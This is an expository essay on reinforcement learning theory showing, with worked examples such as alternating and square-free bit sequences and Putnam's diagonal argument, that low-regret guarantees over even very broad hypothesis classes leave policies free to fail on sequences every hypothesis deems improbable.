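# Why a broader hypothesis class does not protect a policy against observation sequences that every hypothesis finds improbable

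## What does a learning guarantee promise, and in which environments?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies programs, called agents, that learn to act well in environments they do not know in advance. An agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation. Theorists prove performance guarantees, which state that an agent following a certain rule will do nearly as well as if it had known its environment from the start. Each guarantee covers a specified set of possible environments, which may not include the real one.

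### The setting

On each turn, the agent picks one action from a finite set and then receives one observation from another finite set. The history is the finite record of actions and observations so far. A policy gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for every history, including those that nobody expects to see.

An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation after every history and action. It need not be simple or stay the same over time. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use essentially the same definitions and point out that an environment can even contain other agents that are learning too. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of any history, which is the product of the probabilities of each action and observation given everything before it. An environment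 is oblivious if its observations do not depend on the agent's actions, just as the weather does not depend on whether someone carries an umbrella.

The agent does not know which environment it is in. It has a hypothesis class, the set of environments it considers possible, and each environment in the set is a hypothesis. Before the first turn, the agent assigns each hypothesis a positive probability, called its prior weight, and these weights sum to 1. The agent's overall forecast is the mixture, the weighted average of all the hypotheses.

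Bayes' rule then updates the weights by multiplying each one by the probability that its hypothesis gave to the latest observation, and rescaling them to sum to 1. Suppose the class holds two hypotheses about a coin, "fair" and "90% heads", with equal prior weight. After three heads in a row, the weights are about 15% and 85%. The probabilities affect the weights only through their ratio. If one hypothesis had given the observations a probability of one in a million and the other had given them one in a billion, the first would now hold 99.9% of the weight, even though both had predicted terribly.

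### Loss, lifespan and regret

Each turn brings a loss, a number between 0 and 1. (Many papers speak of rewards instead, which is the same thing upside down.) The total loss over an endless run is

L = (1 − γ) · (ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + γ³ℓ₃ + …),

where ℓₜ is the loss on turn t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. One way to read γ is as the chance that the agent survives each turn. On that reading it lives for 1/(1 − γ) turns on average: a hundred turns if γ is 0.99, ten thousand if γ is 0.9999. The factor (1 − γ) in front keeps the scale fixed, so that a loss of 1 on every turn adds up to exactly 1. L is therefore something like the average loss per turn over a lifetime.

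Early mistakes add little to the total loss when the agent's time horizon is long enough. An agent that loses 1 on each of its first thousand turns and nothing afterwards has a total loss of 1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 0.095 when γ is 0.9999 and about 0.001 when γ is 0.999999.

Regret is a policy's expected loss in an environment minus the lowest expected loss any policy could have there. The best policy may rely on full knowledge of the environment, so regret measures the extra loss that comes from not having that knowledge. If an agent's actions make no difference to its loss, its regret is zero, however high the loss is.

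A hypothesis class is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret goes to 0 under every hypothesis in the class as γ goes to 1. The policy may change with γ because an agent with a longer life can explore for longer and still have small regret. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, normalises regret in the same way and studies the same limit. In what follows, a "learning guarantee" is a promise that the regret is small under each hypothesis taken separately, provided the agent lives long enough.

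### Two classes that an agent can learn

A bandit is an environment in which the probabilities of the next observation depend only on the current action. Suppose one slot machine pays out on 30% of pulls and another on 60%, but the gambler doesn't know which is which. A workable policy is to play the machine with the better average so far and keep returning to the other, but less and less often. By the law of large numbers, the averages approach the true rates, so the policy eventually plays the better machine nearly all the time, and the fraction of pulls used for exploring approaches zero. The same approach works with any finite number of machines, so classes of bandits are learnable. Bandit hypotheses cannot represent patterns in the order of results, because under them every pull of the same lever has the same probabilities, whatever came before it.

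Finite-state communicating POMDPs (partially observable Markov decision processes) have memory. The environment is always in one of finitely many hidden states. The current state and the agent's action fix the probabilities of the next state, and the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. "Communicating" means that from any state, some policy leads to any other. For example, an office coffee machine's water tank is either full or empty, but the agent sees only whether coffee comes out. Brewing eventually empties the tank and refilling restores it, so the agent can get from either state to the other.

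Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2005), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets*, proved that a single algorithm attains the best possible long-run average reward in every environment of this kind (they say "connected"), with probability 1. The agent can never reset the environment, so when it compares two strategies, the second trial begins in whatever unknown state the first one left. To deal with this, the algorithm runs a homing routine after each trial. It acts at random for a large, random number of turns, which brings the probabilities of the hidden states close to one fixed distribution, wherever the agent began. The algorithm tests longer and longer strategies in successive phases, and exploits the best one it has found in between. It never stops homing, but by phase t the homing takes up a share of the time on the order of log(t)/t, which goes to zero. An agent whose average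 loss approaches the optimum in this way also has vanishing regret as γ goes to 1, so this class is learnable too.

Neither class contains traps, which are mistakes that no later behaviour can repair. Kosoy describes two environments, one in which action a is harmless and action b permanently ends all reward, and another in which the two actions are swapped. Every policy has high regret in at least one of them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes such mistakes cannot occur. This report can make the same assumption because the failures it examines arise even without traps.

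### A task with nothing to learn

The X/Y task is very easy. The agent has two actions, and it knows from the start that X always costs 0 and Y always costs 1. On each turn it also sees a 0 or a 1 from an oblivious environment, which has no effect on these costs.

Y is a dominated action, which means it has a higher loss than some other action whatever the observations are. The best policy is to always play X, which has a total loss of 0 in every environment, including those that no hypothesis describes. Regret in this task is therefore the expected share of turns, discounted by γ, on which the agent plays Y. A policy that always plays Y has a regret of 1. One that plays Y for a hundred turns and then switches permanently to X has a regret of about 0.01 when γ is 0.9999.

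In most learning problems, a bad action might be an experiment or a reasonable bet that went wrong. Neither explanation applies in the X/Y task, so if an agent still plays Y late in its lifetime, its policy is bad on that history.

### The true environment is not in the class

Learnability concerns environments inside the hypothesis class. To apply it to an actual agent, we must also assume realizability, which means that the true environment is in the class. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that game theorists call this property a "grain of truth" in the prior.

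Meulemans and colleagues restate a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If the prior gives the truth any positive weight, the mixture's forecast of the entire future converges to the true probabilities with probability 1. This holds for whatever policy the agent follows, even if the environment is not stable. The total prediction error also has an upper bound, proportional to the logarithm of 1 divided by the prior weight of the truth. Cutting that weight from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore only doubles the bound.

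Without realizability, most of these guarantees no longer hold. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the mixture still never predicts much worse than the best hypothesis in the class, but this guarantee is weak if the best hypothesis is poor. The weights may oscillate forever, and the probabilities may bear no relation to actual frequencies.

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives the example of an observer who assumes that a coin's flips are independent, with an unknown bias, and treats all biases as equally likely at first. The observer's forecast then follows Laplace's rule, so after h heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the forecast settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is the best that any hypothesis of this kind can do. If the coin instead comes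 up in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the forecast never settles. After the run of sixteen heads, the observer has seen 21 heads in 31 flips and gives heads a probability of two thirds, but the next 32 flips are all tails.

An agent that is part of the world it is learning about has trouble choosing a hypothesis class large enough to include the truth, because a full model of that world has to include the agent and so must be at least as big as the agent that holds it. Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent "can't fit inside its own head". There is also a logical obstacle, which they illustrate with someone mapping a road still under construction while the builders look at the map and deliberately build the road differently. No amount of memory would make that map accurate, and a model that predicts the agent's own choices has the same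 problem if the agent can read the prediction and do the opposite.

A hypothesis here has to supply a probability for each next observation. Demski and Garrabrant grant that a small agent could know the truth in compressed form, say as the laws of physics plus the initial conditions, but the guarantee still fails because an agent that cannot work out the consequences of its physics has no such probabilities to update on. A commenter on Gelb's essay pointed out that a learner can sometimes identify a process it could never simulate. Suppose it must decide whether an unknown function returns the size of the largest clique in a graph (a set of points all joined to one another) or of the largest set with no joined points. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell which one it has by asking about a graph in which every point is joined to every other. Someone replying in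 the same thread accepted the example but called such cases contrived, arguing that it is extremely implausible that anyone could write down a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the real universe. That seems right, though it is a judgement about what people can build and not a theorem.

The problem extends beyond agents with small memories. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, has unlimited computing power and takes every computable environment as a hypothesis. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AIXI is harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so a history that includes its own actions comes from a process outside that class.

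Adding the missing hypothesis by hand does not reliably solve the problem either. Meulemans and colleagues describe two agents, each with a set of hypotheses about the other's policy. If the first agent's actual policy is missing from the second agent's set, adding it changes the second agent's forecast. The second agent's best policy may then change too, and the new policy may be missing from the first agent's set. Adding it there can restart the cycle. Mathematical constructions known as reflective oracles avoid this cycle by building a class rich enough to contain the agents that reason with it. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of these constructions but identify a serious limitation, that the resulting agent still needs unlimited computation.

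In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) call realizability implausible for systems that people might deploy in the open world, because the world contains the agent and other systems at least as complex, and no tractable class will contain a complete description of it. They warn that Bayesian agents can then become "confidently wrong". The coin arithmetic above shows how this can happen, since rescaling gives nearly all the weight to the least bad hypothesis, however bad it is.

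A policy may do tolerably well in an environment outside its hypothesis class, but low regret under every hypothesis in the class does not guarantee this, even if the class is enormous. Regret is an expectation, so under each hypothesis a history counts in proportion to the probability that hypothesis gives it. If that probability is one in a billion, nothing the policy does after the history can add more than a billionth to the regret. The real environment may still produce that history routinely. A policy can therefore have low regret under every hypothesis and behave badly on a sequence to which all of them give a tiny probability.

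## How can a policy with almost no regret fail on a simple, predictable sequence?

If a history is improbable enough, a guarantee no longer constrains what the policy does after it, and simple arithmetic gives the threshold. Even an ordinary-looking sequence such as 010101… can be that improbable.

### How much bad behaviour a guarantee tolerates

Take two policies that choose the same actions everywhere except after one particular history, h, and the histories that continue it. Let n be the number of turns in h. Under any hypothesis, the expected total losses of the two policies differ by at most

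P(h) · γⁿ · R,

where P(h) is the probability of reaching h under that hypothesis, and R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible loss on a single turn (here, R is 1).

The bound holds because the two policies behave identically until a run reaches h. They therefore have the same probability of reaching h, and runs that miss h add the same amount to both expected losses. In runs that pass through h, the losses can differ only after the first n turns, by at most R per turn, and those later turns have a combined weight of (1 − γ)(γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + …) = γⁿ in the total loss. Multiplying Rγⁿ by the probability of reaching h gives the bound. Kosoy states it for oblivious environments and more general discounting, as a step towards a theorem about agents that plan for the worst case.

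If P(h) is tiny, the policy can behave as badly as possible after h while adding almost nothing to its regret. This holds however long the agent lives, because γⁿ never exceeds 1.

To learn, an agent must be allowed to make choices that would be bad under a hypothesis when its observations are improbable under that hypothesis. As David Matolcsi explains in *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism*, an agent whose observations fit one environment much better than another starts acting in ways that suit the first and pays less attention to the second. This adds little to its expected regret under the second environment, because such observations would rarely occur there. For example, a gambler who has watched one slot machine pay out twice as often as another over a thousand pulls stops playing the worse one, even though that record has some tiny probability under the hypothesis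 that the abandoned machine is better. A guarantee that forbade every choice that looks bad under some hypothesis would prevent the gambler from learning. The trouble comes when a history is improbable under every hypothesis, because bad behaviour after it then adds little to expected regret under any of them.

Discounting alone can produce a version of this gap. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, describe a player who can either continue a game and lose nothing or end it and lose 1 unit of payoff. Continuing forever is best. But with a discount factor of 0.99, a plan to continue for 459 turns and then end the game comes within 0.01 of the best plan, because a loss that far away is discounted to less than 0.01 at the start. A player who follows this plan is still certain to reach turn 459 and lose the full unit. Mailath and colleagues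 therefore propose a stricter standard that requires a strategy to be nearly optimal after every history, with the possible gain measured at that point in the game.

Regret is measured from the start, so a large loss after a history h can add little to regret if either factor in the bound, γⁿ or P(h), is small. For any fixed history, moving γ closer to 1 also brings γⁿ closer to 1, but it does not increase P(h).

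A failure mode usually covers many histories. Suppose two policies agree until a run first enters some set of histories. Applying the argument above to each point of entry and adding up the results shows that, with R = 1, their expected losses differ by at most the probability of ever entering the set. An exact formula is more useful for a policy that moves in and out of bad behaviour. The performance difference lemma, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) credits to Kakade and Langford, compares two policies one decision at a time. For each situation the first policy visits, it measures how much worse it is to let that policy choose one action before the second takes over than to have the second take over immediately. It then averages these differences over all visits, with discounting.

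Treating the whole history as the "situation" and comparing a policy in the X/Y task with the one that always plays X, the lemma gives the expected discounted share of turns on which the agent plays Y:

regret = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(the agent plays Y on turn t),

where the sum runs over all turns t = 0, 1, 2, ….

### A policy that fails on 010101…

Observations in the X/Y task do not depend on the agent's actions, so a bandit in this task is a coin with some fixed bias. Suppose the hypothesis class contains only such coins. Matolcsi considers a policy that plays Y as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and plays X forever after the first deviation.

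Under the fair-coin hypothesis, the agent has seen t observations by turn t, and the chance that all of them fit the pattern is (1/2)ᵗ. The regret is therefore

(1 − γ) · (1 + γ/2 + γ²/4 + γ³/8 + …) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ/2).

That is about 0.02 when γ is 0.99 and about 0.002 when γ is 0.999. On average, the agent plays Y twice before the coin breaks the pattern. Some biased coins take slightly longer to break it, because the pattern opens with a 0. The average is highest, at about 2.15 turns, for a coin that shows 1 on about 27% of flips. So the regret under every coin is below 2.2 · (1 − γ), which goes to 0 as γ goes to 1, and by the formal definition this policy learns the whole class.

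In an environment that produces 010101…, the deviation never comes, so the agent plays Y on every turn and has a regret of 1, the highest possible. A longer life does not help, because as γ rises, the regret under each coin shrinks towards 0 while the regret in this environment stays at 1.

Bayesian updating does not expose the problem either. If a coin shows 1 with probability p, the probability of 2k alternating observations is (p(1 − p))ᵏ, which is highest when p is one half. After a thousand alternating observations, the weight of a coin with a 60% bias has fallen by a factor of several hundred million relative to that of the fair coin. Most of the weight ends up on nearly fair coins, much as it would after a thousand flips of a fair coin, even though the probability of this sequence under the fair coin is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

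Someone might notice that the policy above starts badly, but Matolcsi points out that one can attach a failure mode to any reasonable policy. For example, suppose the agent plays X for the first thirty turns. If the observations alternated perfectly, starting with 0, it then switches to Y permanently. Otherwise it keeps playing X. Under every coin, those thirty observations have a probability of at most 2⁻³⁰, just under one in a billion, so the regret is less than a billionth for every coin and every γ. In the alternating environment, the regret is γ³⁰, or about 0.74 when γ is 0.99 and 0.97 when γ is 0.999.

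Testing the agent in simulations of its own hypotheses would almost never reveal this failure. Even with the fair coin, it would take about a billion simulated lifetimes, on average, to see it once. A regret guarantee does not rule out such a policy, although real learning procedures may never produce one.

### Why a noisy world does not rescue the agent

A single observation that breaks the pattern permanently ends the exact 010101 policy's failure. Real processes rarely follow a pattern perfectly, which might suggest that a little noise would be enough to prevent lasting failure.

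It would save this particular agent, but a failure mode that tolerates noise is easy to write down. A repeat is an observation that equals the one before it. Matolcsi's looser policy plays Y after n observations if at most √n of them are repeats and the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most √n. Otherwise it plays X. After 100 observations, for example, the policy allows up to ten repeats. It can also return to Y after switching to X.

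Coins almost never produce such histories when n is large. On average, any coin repeats its previous result on at least half of its flips, and a fair coin does so on exactly half. A hundred fair flips give 99 chances for a repeat, and the probability of getting ten or fewer is about 3 in 10¹⁷. Biased coins are hardly more likely to produce such histories, because the policy accepts only those with nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and no coin makes any one of them more than about 1.65 times as likely as a fair coin does.

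The slack adds some regret early on, when many short histories meet both conditions by chance. Under the fair coin, the agent now plays Y on about seven turns on average instead of two, giving a regret of about 0.007 when γ is 0.999. The regret still goes to 0 as γ goes to 1.

A slack of √n covers a limited number of errors, or noise that becomes rarer over time, but not errors that keep arriving at a constant rate. Suppose the observations alternate, except that each one is flipped independently with a probability of 1%. Two neighbouring observations are then equal when exactly one of them has been flipped, which happens about 2% of the time. The number of equal pairs, about 0.02n, outgrows √n at around 2,500 observations, and from then on the policy mostly plays X.

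A looser rule covers this case too. The agent plays Y whenever fewer than a quarter of the neighbouring pairs so far have been repeats. In the noisy alternating world only 2% of pairs are repeats, so the agent plays Y on nearly every turn. Every coin has a long-run repeat rate of at least a half, and the chance of staying below a quarter falls exponentially with the length of the history. For a thousand fair flips, that chance is less than one in 10⁵⁰. The policy still has vanishing regret under every coin, but it now fails in a family of noisy environments.

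Noise helps only if it makes the real observations plausible under the hypotheses. Flipping each observation with probability one half would erase the alternation and leave a sequence of fair coin flips. With 1% noise, the alternation is still obvious, and the sequence is still very improbable under every hypothesis in the class.

### Random strings and patterned strings

Improbability alone does not make a history dangerous. A fair coin gives every sequence of a thousand flips the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so an agent watching the coin constantly sees histories that its hypotheses considered extremely unlikely. A low-regret guarantee permits bad behaviour after any one of these histories, but this does not mean that the agent could fail at any moment in any world.

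That worry is unfounded for a failure mode built around a single random string. Suppose someone picks a string of a thousand bits by flipping a coin, and the policy fails only after that exact string. In any oblivious environment, the probabilities of all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of this length add up to 1, so their average is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Because the string was chosen at random without reference to the environment, this is also the chance that the environment produces it. The argument requires no knowledge of the environment, so it holds even if the true environment is outside the hypothesis class. The exception is a world where someone knows the string and arranges for the agent to see it.

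A failure mode triggered by a pattern has no such protection, because the world may produce exactly that pattern. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, discuss a closely related puzzle. If a supposedly fair coin comes up tails a thousand times in a row, any reasonable observer concludes that it isn't fair. Yet the same observer would accept an irregular sequence of the same length, which is just as improbable under a fair coin. They argue that classical probability theory cannot explain the difference. Their answer uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string. An event counts against the fair coin if it is both improbable and simple.

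A short program can print a thousand zeros, or 01 five hundred times, but most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of a hundred bits or less, so they can print fewer than 2¹⁰¹ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of a thousand bits. The exact program lengths depend on the programming language, which makes the measure unreliable for short strings. Among long strings, though, only a tiny fraction are patterned, so when one of these occurs, it is probably not by chance.

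There is some evidence that simple patterns are more common than complex ones in real data. Dingle, Kamal and Hamzi (2022), in *A Note on A Priori Forecasting and Simplicity Bias in Time Series*, took about 36,000 series from the World Bank's open data, on topics such as health, energy and education, and turned each into a string of fifteen bits. In one version, each bit recorded whether that year's value was above the series average, and in another, whether the value was rising. The strings that appeared often were simple, whereas each string would have appeared about once if all were equally likely. Using only the complexity of two strings, without fitting to past trends, the researchers could tell which was more common about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

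In their data, strings that switched more often between 0 and 1 tended to be rarer than others of equal complexity. An alternating string like 010101 switches as often as possible, so it may be rarer than its simplicity suggests. This pattern probably arises because yearly statistics about countries change slowly. Other processes alternate regularly, such as a light sensor that takes readings at noon and midnight. A short description is therefore only a rough guide to what an agent will observe, and much depends on the process that generates the observations.

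Simplicity alone does not make a pattern dangerous either. Suppose a policy in the X/Y task plays Y for as long as it sees only zeros. A thousand zeros are even simpler than a thousand alternating bits, but a coin that shows 1 only once in a thousand flips gives them a probability of about 37%. If that coin is in the class, the policy's expected number of turns playing Y under it is about a thousand, and its regret is about 0.5 when γ is 0.999. A guarantee of low regret under that coin would therefore exclude the policy. No coin provides a similar safeguard against a policy that plays Y for as long as it sees 010101…, 00110011…, or any other long pattern with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, because every coin gives such a string of n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ.

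## Does a broader hypothesis class close the gap?

Letting the agent consider more than coins can fix a policy's failure on 010101…, but other sequences, some of them just as orderly, then cause the same failure. A machine with two hidden states can switch between them every turn, showing 0 in one and 1 in the other. Under that hypothesis, a policy that plays Y for as long as the observations alternate has a regret of 1, so a learning guarantee that covers the machine excludes the policy. Adding somewhat larger machines that alternate with 1% noise rules out the looser policies too.

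### A sequence that no finite machine produces

We can broaden the hypothesis class to all finite-state communicating POMDPs, which the algorithm of Even-Dar and colleagues can learn. In the X/Y task, each hypothesis is then a machine that moves among its hidden states with fixed probabilities, regardless of what the agent does, and outputs the bit assigned to its current state.

There is a simple test for whether a policy can fail on an infinite sequence x and still learn the class. Suppose the policy plays Y for as long as the observations match x, and X forever after the first mismatch. Its regret under a hypothesis is

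(1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(the first t observations match x).

These probabilities never increase as t grows, and they converge to the probability that the hypothesis gives the whole infinite sequence x. As γ goes to 1, the regret approaches the same limit, so the policy learns the class if and only if every hypothesis in it gives x probability 0. Every coin gives 010101… probability 0, but the two-state machine gives it probability 1.

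A finite-state machine can give positive probability only to eventually periodic sequences, which repeat one block of bits forever from some point on. To see why, suppose a machine gives a sequence x positive probability c. The probability of the first n bits of x falls towards c as n grows, so it is below 2c for all large n. Given that the first n bits have matched, the probability that all the remaining bits match is c divided by the probability of the first n bits, so it is more than 1/2.

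That chance is an average over the hidden states the machine might be in after n bits. For the average to exceed 1/2, there must be at least one state from which the machine produces the rest of x with a probability above 1/2. This holds for infinitely many values of n, but there are only finitely many states, so one state must do this at two different positions, m and n. Two different continuations cannot both have a probability above 1/2 from the same state, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. So x continues in exactly the same way after position m as after position n, and from there on it repeats with period n − m. (The proof also covers machines that respond to the agent's actions, as long as the agent plays Y on every turn, because the transition probabilities are then fixed again.)

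Many simple sequences are not eventually periodic. A whole number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so 10 is square-free but 12 is not, because 4 divides it. The sequence with a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 everywhere else begins 1110111001101110. If it had period p from some point on, then for any square-free position a beyond that point, a + p, a + 2p, a + 3p and so on would all be square-free. But if q is a prime that does not divide p, one of these numbers is a multiple of q², which is a contradiction. With a period of 36, for example, nine steps from position 1 lead to 325, which is divisible by 25 and so is not square-free.

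A policy that plays Y while the observations follow the square-free sequence therefore learns every finite-state hypothesis, yet has a regret of 1 in a world that produces the sequence. The same construction works in a prediction task, where the agent guesses each bit. A policy may guess every bit of the square-free sequence wrong, even though every fourth bit the agent has seen was 0.

Rudolf Carnap and Hilary Putnam disagreed about a very similar example. Carnap was trying to build an inductive logic, a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) recounts that Carnap wanted to consider only "laws of finite span", in which the probability of the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam objected that such a system could never learn that the prime-numbered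 positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take a law like that seriously. Laws of finite span are a special case of finite-state machines, and the prime-number pattern is not eventually periodic either (if it eventually repeated with period p, then for any large enough prime a, a + ap would also be prime, but it equals a(p + 1)). Carnap's reply is reasonable for physics, but an agent's observations may come from a computer program or another person, either of which could easily list primes or square-free numbers.

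### How close finite machines come

Finite machines can approximate the square-free sequence closely. A cycle of 36 states that shows 0 at multiples of 4 or 9, and 1 elsewhere, first differs from the sequence at position 25 and differs at about 6% of positions in the long run. Under this hypothesis, the failing policy plays Y for 25 turns, which gives a regret of about 0.0025 when γ is 0.9999. Another machine could match the first million bits exactly before it starts repeating. Under that hypothesis, an agent with the same γ would almost certainly die before the policy switched to X, so the regret is practically 1. The regret goes to 0 under both hypotheses as γ goes to 1, but under the second it becomes small only when γ is much closer to 1.

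Close approximations also limit how noisy the observations can be for this failure to occur. Suppose a policy plays Y whenever fewer than 1% of the observations so far differ from the square-free sequence. A machine that tracks divisibility by the squares of all primes up to 17 is wrong on only 0.8% of positions, so the policy would keep playing Y on that machine's output, and the guarantee excludes the policy. The simplest such machine has about 260 billion states, but it is finite, so it belongs to the class.

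Other sequences, such as the doubling runs of heads and tails in Gelb's essay, allow failures that persist despite plenty of noise. Suppose a policy plays Y whenever fewer than 20% of the observations so far differ from that pattern. The share of heads in any finite-state machine's output settles down, so all sufficiently long stretches late in the output have about the same share. The doubling pattern consists of enormous stretches of only heads or only tails, and at any late point heads and tails each make up roughly a third or more of its results so far. The machine's output therefore differs from the pattern in about a third or more of positions. With probability 1, the policy eventually stops playing Y under every finite-state hypothesis, so its regret vanishes. But in a world with doubling runs and 10% noise, it plays Y on nearly every turn.

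### Every countable class leaves sequences out

However broad a class is, if its hypotheses can be put in a list, even an infinite one, we can construct a sequence that the class misses.

We can build a sequence one bit at a time by always adding the bit that has the lower probability under the mixture, given the history so far, or 0 if the two are tied. Each added bit has a probability of at most 1/2, so the mixture gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. The mixture is a weighted sum of the hypotheses, and no term can exceed the total, so a hypothesis with prior weight w gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ/w.

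Suppose a policy plays Y for as long as the observations follow this sequence. Under a hypothesis of weight w, the chance that the policy is still playing Y after t observations is at most 2⁻ᵗ/w, and never more than 1. The expected number of turns on Y is the sum of these chances, which is at most log₂(1/w) + 2. Even for a hypothesis of weight one in a million, that is fewer than 22 turns, so the regret is below 0.0022 when γ is 0.9999. The policy therefore learns every hypothesis in the class, but it fails completely on the constructed sequence because it never stops playing Y.

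Suppose an agent's hypotheses are coins of every possible bias, all equally likely at first. Its mixture then follows Laplace's rule. The first forecast is a tie, so the recipe outputs 0. The probability of a 1 is now one third, so the recipe outputs 1, the less likely symbol. The forecast is then tied again, and the sequence continues 010101….

Suppose the agent's designer adds 010101… to the class with a weight of 1% and scales the other weights down to make room. The forecast for the first bit now leans very slightly towards 0, so the recipe starts with a 1, which refutes the new hypothesis. The full sequence it produces is 10 followed by 010101…. If the designer adds this sequence too, the recipe produces another. Even if the designer adds every sequence that the recipe would produce this way, the class is still countable, and the recipe works on it too.

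Nearly all infinite binary sequences have probability zero under every hypothesis in a countable class. A single hypothesis can give probability above 1/2 to at most one sequence, above 1/3 to at most two, and so on, so it gives positive probability to only countably many. Because the class is countable, its hypotheses together also give positive probability to only countably many sequences, out of uncountably many. By the test above, a policy may fail on any one of the remaining sequences and still learn the class.

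Most of those sequences are random-looking strings that we have no reason to expect. But if the agent's forecasts have a short description, so does the sequence from the recipe, because a program that computes the forecasts needs only a few more lines to print it. We therefore can't dismiss it for the same reason as the random strings. Still, a process unrelated to the agent would produce this sequence only by coincidence, as with 010101…, and the most likely source is someone who knows the agent's prior and wants the agent to fail. The recipe proves that no countable class is complete, but it does not establish how often an agent would encounter a sequence that its class leaves out.

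### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam used essentially the same construction against Carnap in 1963, and Sterkenburg (2026) gives a modern version in *Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose a prediction method is computable and eventually predicts every computable sequence correctly. We can build a sequence by running the method and always choosing a next bit to which it assigns a probability of at most 1/2. This sequence is computable because the method is. But the method never assigns the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it fails on this sequence. Therefore no method can satisfy both conditions.

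A mixture over all computable hypotheses can be defined, because there are only countably many programs, but the argument shows that no computer could calculate its forecasts. Any agent that people can build must have computable forecasts, so it fails to learn some computable sequence, however many hypotheses it starts with.

Another option is to require less than full computability and allow predictors whose probabilities a computer can only approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value without showing how far away it is. Putnam's construction does not apply directly to these predictors, because the computer can eventually confirm that a probability is above 1/2 but may never be able to confirm that it is below. Sterkenburg instead extends the sequence with 1s until the estimates prove that the predictor gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, then adds a single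 0 and starts again. Each run of 1s eventually ends, because a sequence that consists of 1s from some point on is computable, and the predictor is supposed to learn every computable sequence. The result is a computable sequence on which the forecasts never converge.

Adding forecasts that a computer can approximate only in the limit, with no guarantee that later estimates are better than earlier ones, does not close the gap either. Sterkenburg repeats Putnam's construction with a hypothetical device that can determine which programs halt, and points out that similar devices extend the result through every level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems. Each larger class needs a more powerful predictor to cover it, and that predictor falls outside the class.

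Putnam thought that scientists escape the argument because they propose theories as they go along instead of working from a fixed list. At each point they use the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If someone ever proposes the true theory, this method will eventually adopt it and keep it. In the earlier paper, Sterkenburg replies that the comparison is unfair. A Bayesian agent also finds the truth if the truth is on its list, and "use the earliest surviving proposal" is only a framework until someone says where the proposals come from. If a computable rule generates them, the complete method is computable, and the diagonal construction produces a sequence on which it fails. If they come from people, the guarantee depends on what those people think of. Giving an agent a modest class and letting it invent more hypotheses when needed may well work in practice, but it does not guarantee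 success on every computable sequence.

### Breadth dilutes protection

A broader class improves an agent's forecasts. Sterkenburg proves a precise version of this claim for logarithmic loss, the sum of −log₂ of the probability assigned to each observed bit. On every sequence, including those outside the class, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis with weight w by at most log₂(1/w).

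On the first thousand bits of the square-free sequence, a fair coin has a loss of 1,000. A finite-state machine that always outputs 0 at multiples of 4 and 9, and outputs 1 elsewhere with a probability of 91%, has a loss of about 284. If the agent gives this machine a weight of one in a million, the mixture has a loss of at most 304 and so predicts the sequence much better than the coin does. But the machine still gives these thousand bits a probability below one in 10⁸⁵, so a regret guarantee allows the agent to ignore its own good forecasts and play Y.

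A broader class also has a drawback, because its prior weights must still add up to 1. A Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest expected loss under the mixture, and practical algorithms usually only come close to it. In the X/Y task, always playing X is Bayes-optimal with a loss of 0, so a policy within ε of optimal has an average regret, weighted by the prior, of at most ε. The policy's regret under a hypothesis with weight w is multiplied by w in that average, so that regret can be at most ε/w.

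This bound is useful only if w is larger than ε. If ε is 0.001, the regret is at most 0.1 under a hypothesis with a weight of 1%, but it could be 1, the maximum, under a hypothesis with a weight of 0.05%. This can happen if the hypothesis predicts one particular sequence with certainty and the policy plays Y for as long as that sequence continues. As γ approaches 1, the average regret approaches the mixture's probability for the sequence. If no other hypothesis gives the sequence positive probability, the mixture's probability equals the hypothesis's own weight, which is below ε, so the agent can be nearly Bayes-optimal and still fail completely under a hypothesis in its class.

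At most 1/ε hypotheses can have a weight of ε or more. A policy within 0.001 of optimal therefore has this kind of protection for at most a thousand hypotheses, whether the class contains two thousand or infinitely many. Suppose a designer expands the class from 100 equally likely periodic sequences to 10,000. Each hypothesis used to have a weight of 1%, which kept the policy's regret under it below 0.1. Now each has a weight of 0.01%, and a patient agent may fail completely in any nine of them and still be within 0.001 of optimal.

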